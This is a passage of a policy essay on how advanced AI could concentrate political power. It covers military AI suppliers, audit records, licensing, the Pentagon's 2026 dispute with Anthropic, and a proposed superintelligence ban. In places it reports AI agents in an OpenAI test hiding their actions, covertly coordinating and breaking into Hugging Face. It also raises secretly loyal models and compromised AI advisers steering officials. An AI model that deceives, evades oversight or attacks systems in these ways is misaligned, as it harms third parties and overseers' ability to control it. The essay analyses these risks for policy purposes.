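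Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. This rule is easier to state than a general duty to obey the law, and it leaves the response to any domestic uprising to human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

Law-following AI would be least useful against an executive coup, because a leader with a compliant legislature can change the law first. The AI would then enforce the new laws, with no change to its software.

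### Several suppliers for military and government systems

If one company designs all of an army's AI, a single secret loyalty or software flaw could affect every unit. Forethought recommends using several suppliers that rely on different developers' models, because five drone manufacturers that all used the same model for design would share its weaknesses.

As of 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies, including Google and xAI, to use their AI on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Having several suppliers is a good start, but eight may offer less protection than it seems. If eight suppliers each provided an equal share of a fully automated force, each would control 12.5% of it, slightly more than the tenth that Davidson thinks could be enough to seize power. The tenth is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that having several suppliers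 will protect a country only if their systems monitor one another and the others resist when one goes wrong.

Having several suppliers does not help either if they have all accepted the same bad rule. If all eight companies train their systems to put the president's orders first, the president does not need the systems to be secretly loyal. Officials who award contracts could also remove this safeguard by dropping suppliers until one is left.

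### Records and equal access for legislators and courts

A president's aides might use a government AI model for months to prepare lawsuits against opposition candidates. Legislators could discover this if the system recorded who used it, for what purpose and with how much computing power, and if people outside the president's control could read the records. Forethought wants those readers to include members of every major party. Courts could then compare the requests with the official duties of the people who made them. The agency running the model would also have to keep copies of the records elsewhere, since it could otherwise delete or classify anything embarrassing.

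Records can be unreliable if the system that makes them has a flaw, like the one that could have let OpenAI's agents hide their actions. Forethought suggests another kind of record, a digital fingerprint of each model taken straight after training and stored in several places. The fingerprint would no longer match if the model's weights later changed, but it would not reveal a loyalty that someone had inserted during training.

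Seeing how a rival used a better model is also much less useful than having that model. Forethought says that boards, auditors, legislators from several parties and other trusted outsiders should get the same access to strategic AI as the head of state and the company's executives. It makes an exception for AI that can design weapons, which it says few people should use and several public bodies should oversee. The executive branch could end shared access by declaring a model too dangerous to share, which would sometimes be true.

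### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal what the records leave out. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and legal protection against retaliation. Even Ball, who is sceptical of regulation, supports this. But a legislature could repeal the protection, and an agency could weaken it by prosecuting whistleblowers for revealing secrets.

But whistleblower laws offer no protection if a chief executive employs nobody who might use them. Forethought therefore wants human teams to keep control of different stages of AI development even after AI could do all of the work. It also proposes that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. However, an AI that reports its users could make serious mistakes, and whoever receives its reports would learn a great deal about everyone else. Protecting a legislature, for example, would not justify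 giving the security services a live feed of every official's requests.

### The arithmetic of shared approval

Many of these safeguards require several people to agree. Forethought suggests two arrangements for autonomous weapons. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates. Or a large group could act on an order only after several senior people had approved it, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

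Suppose that an order needs approval from three officials, and that each would collude in a coup with probability 10% (an invented figure). If they decide independently, the probability that all three collude is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

One official alone would be a hundred times more likely to go along than all three. But this assumes that the officials decide independently, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a plotter has compromised an AI adviser, and all three officials ask it whether an order is legal and always follow its advice. If the adviser has a 10% chance of persuading them, it persuades either all three or none, so the probability that all three go along is 10% again.

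Reality would probably be somewhere in between. Let c be the probability that the three officials act as one, because they share an adviser or owe their jobs to the same person. The chance that all three collude is then

c × 0.1 + (1 − c) × 0.001.

| Chance that the officials act as one (c) | Chance that three officials all collude | Chance that five officials all collude |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
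| 10% | 1.09% | 1.001% |
| 50% | 5.05% | 5.0005% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Even a 10% chance that three officials will act as one makes collusion among them about eleven times more likely. Adding two more officials then hardly helps. A country would do much better to give the three existing officials separate advisers and have different institutions appoint them.

Shared approval can also delay urgent orders. If each official is unreachable 5% of the time, an order that needs all three will be held up about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Armed forces under attack would not accept that risk for every decision, and a president could use one bad delay as a reason to abolish the rule. It makes more sense to require more approvals for larger operations, as Forethought suggests, and to leave small defensive ones to a single officer.

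### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company said in its court petition that the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

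On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk in early March. The Defense Department then gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred its contractors from using them in department work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

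There is a serious democratic case against Anthropic. Voters elected Trump, and Congress can restrain the army by law, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. If a company can decide which lawful missions a military model will perform, it has a veto over part of defence policy. Anthropic's limits may be admirable today, but its next chief executive might refuse to support a war that Congress had approved. The head of a private company would also be deciding how software inside the armed forces behaves, which is uncomfortably close to the danger in Forethought's company path.

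However, a government can usually still govern when a supplier refuses to sell it something. The Pentagon had agreements with the eight other companies about two months after Trump's announcement. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly, so officials could read them and decide not to buy, whereas a secret loyalty works only if the buyer doesn't know about it. "All lawful uses" also doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. On classified systems, the department's own lawyers would usually decide first, and the question might never reach a court. Robodebt shows that a government can also ignore its own lawyers.

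Harris and Cho report that Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, but objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough. The objection to weapons will no longer apply if models become reliable enough, yet reliable autonomous weapons would be much more useful than unreliable ones to someone plotting to seize power.

Anthropic's refusal looks more like a check on the government than a replacement for it, because it was public and the government had other possible suppliers. That judgement would change if Anthropic were the only possible supplier, or if it altered a model in the middle of an operation. The refusal was still a weak safeguard. Forethought had hoped that contract terms would be hard to remove because governments cannot change them alone, but the Defense Department could replace the company instead of changing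 the terms.

### How the courts responded

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a temporary order in the company's favour. She said the government was free not to use Claude but seemed to be punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, DW reported. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

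The two courts then reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the company needs a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Whether the government punished Anthropic's speech | Yes | No, the cause was a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

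The law in the D.C. Circuit case covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and that otherwise the government could punish any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction the government disliked.

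The majority's reading could undermine model specifications as a political safeguard. A developer that trains a model to refuse to help with a coup is also restricting what the model will do for the government. The judges did not consider such a refusal, and a defense secretary would still have to find a significant risk and show that milder measures were not reasonably available. But a secretary who wanted to remove the safeguard could cite the ruling as precedent. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

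On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

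### How Congress responded

Congress could settle the argument by writing the limits itself, and a Senate committee tried. In June 2026, the Armed Services Committee added rules on military AI to the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and shut them down. The Pentagon would have to record how the weapons select targets, and track failures and near misses. The rules would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

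These rules match several safeguards that Forethought recommends, but they have gaps. They are less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators, although surveillance was one of Anthropic's two limits. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it assigned testing of the weapons to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds.

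Senate Democrats then blocked the bill in July for an unrelated reason, to protest against the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46 in favour, ten short of the 60 needed.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses in November and promised investigations into AI companies and surveillance. They will have 56 Senate seats, too few to pass most bills without Republican help, and Trump can veto what they do pass. Even a statute might not be enough. According to War on the Rocks, the administration has denied that Congress has the authority to limit its power over defence, so Congress would have to enforce its rules through funding, oversight and even impeachment. Funding is probably the most practical of these for autonomous weapons,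 provided Congress withholds the money before the Pentagon has bought them.

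## Licences, pauses and bans

Congress can restrain the Pentagon as a buyer of AI by withholding money. A licensing law would restrain the companies that build AI by requiring them to get permission before they train or release their most capable models. Some politicians want to go further and halt frontier development until new rules exist, or ban superintelligence for good. Any of these measures might stop a reckless company. But whoever grants the licences, ends the pause or enforces the ban would have a great deal of power over everyone who wants to build or use AI.

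### How a licence would work

A licensing law needs a threshold to determine which models it covers. Legislators can base it on training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance, or on abilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, though nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. They can also combine the two, using compute to decide who must apply for a licence and abilities to decide who gets one.

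Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations, and a company plans a training run of 4 × 10^25. It sends the licensing authority a plan that covers the computers it will use, how it will stop thieves from copying the weights, and when it will interrupt training to test the model. The authority approves the plan. After training, government scientists spend six weeks trying to get the model to help them make weapons and break into networks. The model gives useful advice about a dangerous virus in four of 200 attempts.

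That result is worrying but hard to interpret, because a good library might contain the same advice. The officials have to use their judgement, and might refuse permission, demand better safeguards or allow sales only to customers whose identity the company has verified. After the release, inspectors would check that the model on sale is the one the scientists tested. If it were not, the authority could fine the company or withdraw its licence. An audit law could require the same tests without making the company wait for permission.

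### The case for asking permission first

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, makes the best-known argument for licensing. It describes three problems. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect and may not notice until people are using it. Safeguards can fail after release, as users find ways around them or connect the model to new tools. Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, copies can spread faster than any authority can act.

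These problems make it risky to wait for harm and then punish whoever caused it. A regulator can fine a reckless bank and make it repay its customers, but no fine would recall a pathogen or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the white paper was more tentative about licensing than the reaction to it suggests. It suggested either empowering an authority to punish developers who break safety standards, or requiring licences for the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI.

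The break-in at Hugging Face supports the concern about unexpected abilities, since OpenAI did not expect the agents it had separated to find a way to share messages. But the agents attacked during a test, so requiring a licence to release the model would have been too late. Only a licence to develop the model, with conditions on how the company ran its tests, could have helped.

### Howard's argument that licences concentrate power

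Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that licensing would do the most damage if progress continued and AI became as powerful as the white paper's supporters feared. If progress levels off, he thinks licences would be unnecessary and might cause some regulatory capture, in which firms steer the regulator that oversees them, but he considers that outcome tolerable.

Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself, just as nobody can make a computer that cannot send a blackmail threat. He concludes that if the law demands safety, developers must keep the model and offer the public a restricted service, such as a chatbot that refuses some requests. Howard is right that a developer cannot guarantee safety, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a licence need not require a guarantee. Governments license aircraft and medicines that sometimes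 kill people, because officials have judged the risk low enough.

Howard then argues that people inside the company keep the full model, which is far more powerful than the service. They can study its weights, retrain it for new purposes and use it without restrictions. This has happened, but in a country without a licensing law, where AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their weights secret. Howard wants developers to publish their weights, and licensing could widen the gap between insiders and the public if it prevented this. It could also narrow the gap, for example by requiring developers to give opposition legislators the same access as the president.

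Howard expects the insiders' advantage to grow, because they can use the full model to build a better one, then use that one to build another. The evidence for this is mixed. No company was far ahead of all its rivals on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026, and the best open-weight model was about 12 points behind the leader at the end of that month. But if the leading companies were all pulling away from everyone else with models they use only internally, the index would not show it.

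Finally, Howard predicts that ambitious people will seek jobs wherever they can control access to the best models, and that the licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". The Trump administration took control of releases in summer 2026 even though it had no licensing statute, which suggests he was right that this power is tempting.

Howard mainly worried that large companies would capture the board. He noted that many of the people who wrote the white paper had connections to OpenAI and Google. In 2026, officials sometimes controlled the companies instead. But the companies had influence too. Trump reportedly postponed his executive order after technology leaders called, and then signed a weaker version. An industry can capture a regulator by weakening it, as well as by getting rules that keep out competitors.

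Howard gives good reasons to fear a badly designed licensing board, but he is less convincing when he implies that we can avoid concentrated power by having no board.

### Regulating use instead of development

Howard would instead regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. Someone who used a model to commit a crime would be liable, but the model's maker usually would not. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment directly. If criminals could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, Howard would secure the printers, which he argues is a much smaller job than restricting all the world's computers.

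This approach is attractive for democracy because ordinary courts and many separate agencies would enforce the rules, leaving no single board in control. Securing DNA printers would also help regardless of what else governments do, because it works even against people who already have a dangerous model.

The weak point in Howard's argument is the claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI's agents harmed another company while OpenAI was still testing them. Howard could reasonably reply that a test with access to a computer network counts as use, but rules about use would then have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories. Inspecting laboratories to enforce those rules would be much like inspecting them to enforce a licence.

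Howard also argues that limits on development would require police to watch everyone's computers. People could train a large model by linking thousands of gaming machines over the internet, since these contain the same sort of chips as those used for training. If 100,000 gamers each contributed 3 × 10^13 useful operations a second, together they would reach 10^25 operations in about 39 days. That rate is generous, because home internet connections would slow the machines down. Even at that rate, the run of 2 × 10^29 operations that Epoch thinks feasible by 2030 would take about 2,100 years. Howard's objection is therefore serious if the law sets a low threshold, but not if it covers only the very largest training runs.

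### What a few years of delay would be worth

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy slowly, raised more practical objections in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Criminals would ignore licensing rules. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so eventually more people will be able to afford to train a model of a given ability than regulators can police. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, could be trained in two months on 384 specialised chips for less than $1 million. In their view, licensing would delay the risks by a few years at most.

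The record since then mostly supports them. In July 2023, Howard judged that the best open models were not as good as GPT-4, and open models have long since overtaken it. GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, so strict licences for models at its level would have delayed many harmless products for little benefit. But a delay of a few years could be very valuable if the next threshold is dangerous. In that time, election offices could repair their software, laboratories could secure their equipment, and a legislature could hold hearings and pass a law.

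Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about only a handful of licensed companies building the best models. If every employer uses the same model to screen applicants, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to find a job anywhere. One security flaw could affect thousands of apps. The companies would influence what people may say to a chatbot and perhaps what they believe. These are good reasons to want more developers, although much of this concentration already exists.

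The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, objects that licensing requirements in a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn would hurt start-ups more than established developers. Fixed costs do hurt smaller companies more. An application that costs $5 million adds only 0.5% to a $1 billion training budget, but it doubles a $5 million budget. Requiring licences only for large training runs would largely solve this, because a start-up that could only afford a small run would not need one.

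Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the white paper, has conceded that it should have said more about centralisation. He denies that he and his co-authors were indifferent to the problem, since he and several of them had already written about it. O'Keefe agrees with Howard that developers should normally be free to publish their models, but thinks there should be exceptions. When he and his co-authors asked Howard whether he would still favour publishing an AI system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the right to vote, Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb.

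O'Keefe objects that this leaves Howard with no policy if he is wrong. The objection is fair, but supporters of licensing should likewise have to explain what would happen if a president who wanted to stay in office illegally took control of the licensing authority.

### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a level of ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take

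10^25 / g^t

operations after t years. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, the same ability takes 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The true rate is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor report that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, which is about 1.7 times a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it rises 1.7 times each year |
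|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

If the threshold stays at 10^25 operations, developers will soon need no licence to build the models that worried legislators. Improvements after training make this worse, because with the fivefold gain that Bullock and colleagues reported, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations could perform like one above the threshold.

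If legislators lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, the law will reach many more people. Suppose a run of 10^25 operations costs $30 million (an invented figure), the price of computing stays the same, and efficiency triples each year. Training a model of the same ability would then cost $3.3 million after two years and about $370,000 after four. An authority that began by supervising a dozen rich companies would end up supervising universities, small businesses and hobbyists. The 100,000 gamers could finish a run at the two-year threshold in about four days, so the police would have reason to take an interest in home computers.

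A fixed threshold also covers more companies every year as their budgets grow, even though it misses more of the abilities it was meant to catch. Epoch based its projection on models that used about 2 × 10^25 operations, already twice the threshold in this example.

The third choice is to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The authority would supervise only a few developers and examine new abilities when they first appear, while accepting that older ones will spread. This seems the best option for democracy because it needs the least surveillance. But it works only if society uses the time before new abilities spread to prepare, for example by securing DNA printers, as Howard suggests.

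Someone also has to be able to change the threshold. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, it covers systems above 10^26 operations, and officials could adopt another definition only with Congress's approval. An earlier bill, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), used the same figure and would have required the commerce secretary to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years.

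Congress is slow, and a two-year delay in updating the threshold could leave it wrong by a factor of nine. But an official who can change the threshold freely could lower it to cover a small developer that had annoyed the president. A statute could let officials change it by up to a factor of three each year and require a vote in Congress for any larger change.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

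In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). On 3 September, Sanders announced a more ambitious bill with Representative Greg Casar. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

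Critics usually underrate the case for a ban. Licensing lets some companies have a technology that others may not, but a ban that works would prevent any president or chief executive from having exclusive access to superintelligence, because nobody would have it. It would also help to preserve citizens' leverage, since governments would still need people for work that only superintelligence could take over. Less powerful AI would remain available. Casar told reporters that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

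Deciding what to ban is difficult. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Some models already on sale arguably fit this definition. By 23 September the sponsors had changed it to AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains", according to a press release reproduced by the Orlando Advocate in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

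The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents have already carried out such an attack, and persuasive chatbots have told people many false things. The permanent ban would therefore also depend on an agency's judgement, since officials could ban most frontier models or perhaps none, depending on how broadly they read the list.

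### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The House version, H.R. 10538, generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules.

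A pause would give legislators time, but it would affect companies unequally. The bill reached Congress the day after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. If the pause had begun that day, Anthropic could have kept selling its model, while a rival with a better model still in testing would have had to wait. Anthropic would also have needed an exception to retrain Opus if it had found a dangerous flaw.

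After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

Under the bill, decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means dissolving the company and cancelling its charter. These penalties would deter even very rich companies, which might treat a fine as a business expense. But they would also make executives afraid to challenge an official who could accuse them of recklessness.

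Forfeiture may be the penalty most dangerous to democracy. According to Tom's Guide, companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, and forfeited property normally goes to the government. The department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but an unlicensed model short of superintelligence might still be better than anything the government had, and officials could then use the safety law to acquire it.

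The press release says that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, so the ban's scope depends on whether "entity" includes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. In Return Mail v. Postal Service (2019), the Supreme Court presumed that the word "person" in a statute does not cover the federal government. If the ban applied only to companies, the government would be the only organisation allowed to build superintelligence, and control over it would be highly concentrated.

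### Who could restrain the department

HK01 reports that the president would appoint the secretary. The Senate would have to confirm the choice, as it does for other cabinet members. Scientists would sit on an advisory board, but Sanders and Casar's summary gives the board no power to overrule anyone. As with any federal agency, the ordinary checks would be lawsuits, congressional inquiries and budget cuts. Courts may be reluctant to intervene when the government cites national security, as the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic showed.

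| Power of the department | How a president could misuse it | What would make misuse harder |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Lowering it to catch a critic's company | A cap on annual changes, with larger ones left to Congress |
| Ending the pause | Leaving posts empty so that the pause never ends | An expiry date that only Congress can extend |
| Approving models | Clearing a friend's model in days and a critic's in months | Published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and appeals |
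| Disabling a system | Switching off a model the opposition uses in a campaign | Approval by a judge within days |
| Seizing assets | Keeping a seized model for the president's staff | Destruction of the weights, or custody by a court |

None of these checks would make the law much weaker against a dangerous model. Deadlines are the most awkward, because a company could use up the time allowed by answering questions slowly, but the law could pause the deadline while officials waited for an answer.

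The Hawley-Blumenthal bill raises a similar problem. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, published by MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, praises the bill for giving the government early knowledge of the most advanced systems. But the Senate text also lists "potential nationalization" among the measures for preventing or managing superintelligence. If the government took over the leading AI project during an emergency, the result could easily be the committee of nine with its secret tests.

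Neither the ban nor the pause is likely to become law soon. The Sanders-Casar bill drew support from some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind but was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On 4 November, after the Democrats won both houses, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for her party to make a pause and a ban its priority from the first day. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress. Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

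### What an international limit would need

An American ban would not bind China, and Casar said some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere. Even if both governments wanted a ban, each would need to verify that the other was complying, and Koonin doubts that this is possible for frontier development.

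Howard discusses one way verification might work, proposed in 2023 by Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert. Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check that these records explained the snapshots. Governments would also track where chips go after they leave the factory, so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run.

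Inspectors could therefore detect an illegal run without watching it happen. But every major chip manufacturer would have to take part, since a developer trying to cheat would buy from any that refused. Governments would also need to account for chips sold before the agreement. Better algorithms would gradually make smaller collections of chips dangerous, so inspectors would have to visit more places over time to enforce the same limit. Shavit rejected the idea of "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers".

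An international inspectorate would know where most of the world's computing power was and what people were doing with it. That information could help a government steal a model or sabotage a rival. The United States and China could instead inspect each other, which would avoid creating a powerful new agency but leave every other country dependent on what they chose to reveal.

Governments that agree to restrict advanced AI might exempt themselves. The treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons let five countries keep theirs, and an AI agreement could allow the United States and China one advanced project each. This might be safer than a race, but each project would have no legal competitor, and the people running it would have exclusive access to its AI. Citizens would therefore need to know what their government had kept as well as what it had promised to give up. In the United States,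 two thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents often make less formal agreements without that vote.

### The talks between the United States and China

Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a ban with Xi. Roll Call reported that Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win.

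On 25 September, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. In its statement the following day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

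A channel or a dialogue could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, although neither limits what either country may train or puts inspectors in data centres. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might assume that the American government had ordered the attack. They would now have someone to ask, but an accurate answer might not come quickly, since OpenAI needed about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

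## Open models, public AI and the number of leading developers

One way to protect democracy is to spread powerful AI so widely that no government or company has tools its critics lack. Licences and bans instead restrict access to keep it from people who might misuse it. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, argues that nobody should have "a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself. Barak compares today's AI to the computers of the 1960s, which only large organisations could afford until hobbyists in California pushed for small, cheap ones. He admits that AI is currently moving the other way, towards ever larger data centres.

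### Matching the powerful and examining what they use

A government might use AI to draft 400 pages of emergency regulations over a weekend and ask the legislature to approve them on Monday. Three opposition lawyers could not read them properly in that time, but with a model about as good as the government's, they might find a clause on page 312 that lets a minister postpone an election. A newspaper could use the same model to compare 40,000 public contracts.

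If a future version of Robodebt relied on an AI model, a woman disputing her bill would gain little from having an equally capable model of her own. To examine the system, her lawyer would need to run her case through the agency's model and see which facts changed the answer. Open weights make this easier, because outsiders can download the model the agency started from, but the agency would still have to disclose its modifications and instructions.

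Neither use would stop a ruler who no longer cares about courts or elections, but both could make it harder for a ruler to reach that point unnoticed.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about as capable as the best closed models had been three months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open model with the first closed model on public sale to match its score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trailed closed models by 177 days. The best closed model had by then reached 368 points.

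Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that the model was similar in overall ability to an OpenAI model from the previous December, which makes the lag about six months. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, so public scores may overstate their models' ability.

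The gap between open and closed models also looks wider on a newer test. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in November so that companies could not train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the revised index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. This 18-point gap is up from about 12 in September, although some of the increase must come from the change of test.

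According to Tom's Hardware, the lag of Chinese models behind American ones could grow to nine months. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies. American developers have also made it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Many people believe Chinese companies relied on distillation to catch up, though several of the companies deny this.

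A lag in months is hard to picture, but we can convert it roughly into the length of task a model can do. METR measures how long various tasks take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every D days, a closed model with a lead of L days can do tasks that are

2^(L/D)

times as long. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic's estimate in June was about four months.

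| Lag of the open model | Gap if task length doubles every four months | Gap if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Four months (average in early 2026) | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 177 days (Amazon Ergo) | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| Nine months (possible, according to Tom's Hardware) | 4.8 times | 8.2 times |

If the open model lags the closed one by four months, then when the closed model can do a task that takes a person two days, the open one can do a task that takes about one day, or a little less if progress is fast. These figures are rough because the lags come from general test scores and the doubling times from task lengths.

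This lag matters more when a deadline is near. If a president's aides get exclusive use of a new model four months before an election, the opposition will get an open equivalent around polling day. In a court case that lasts two years, the same lag would do little harm. The true lag is also longer than these figures, which start from the day a company puts its model on sale. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

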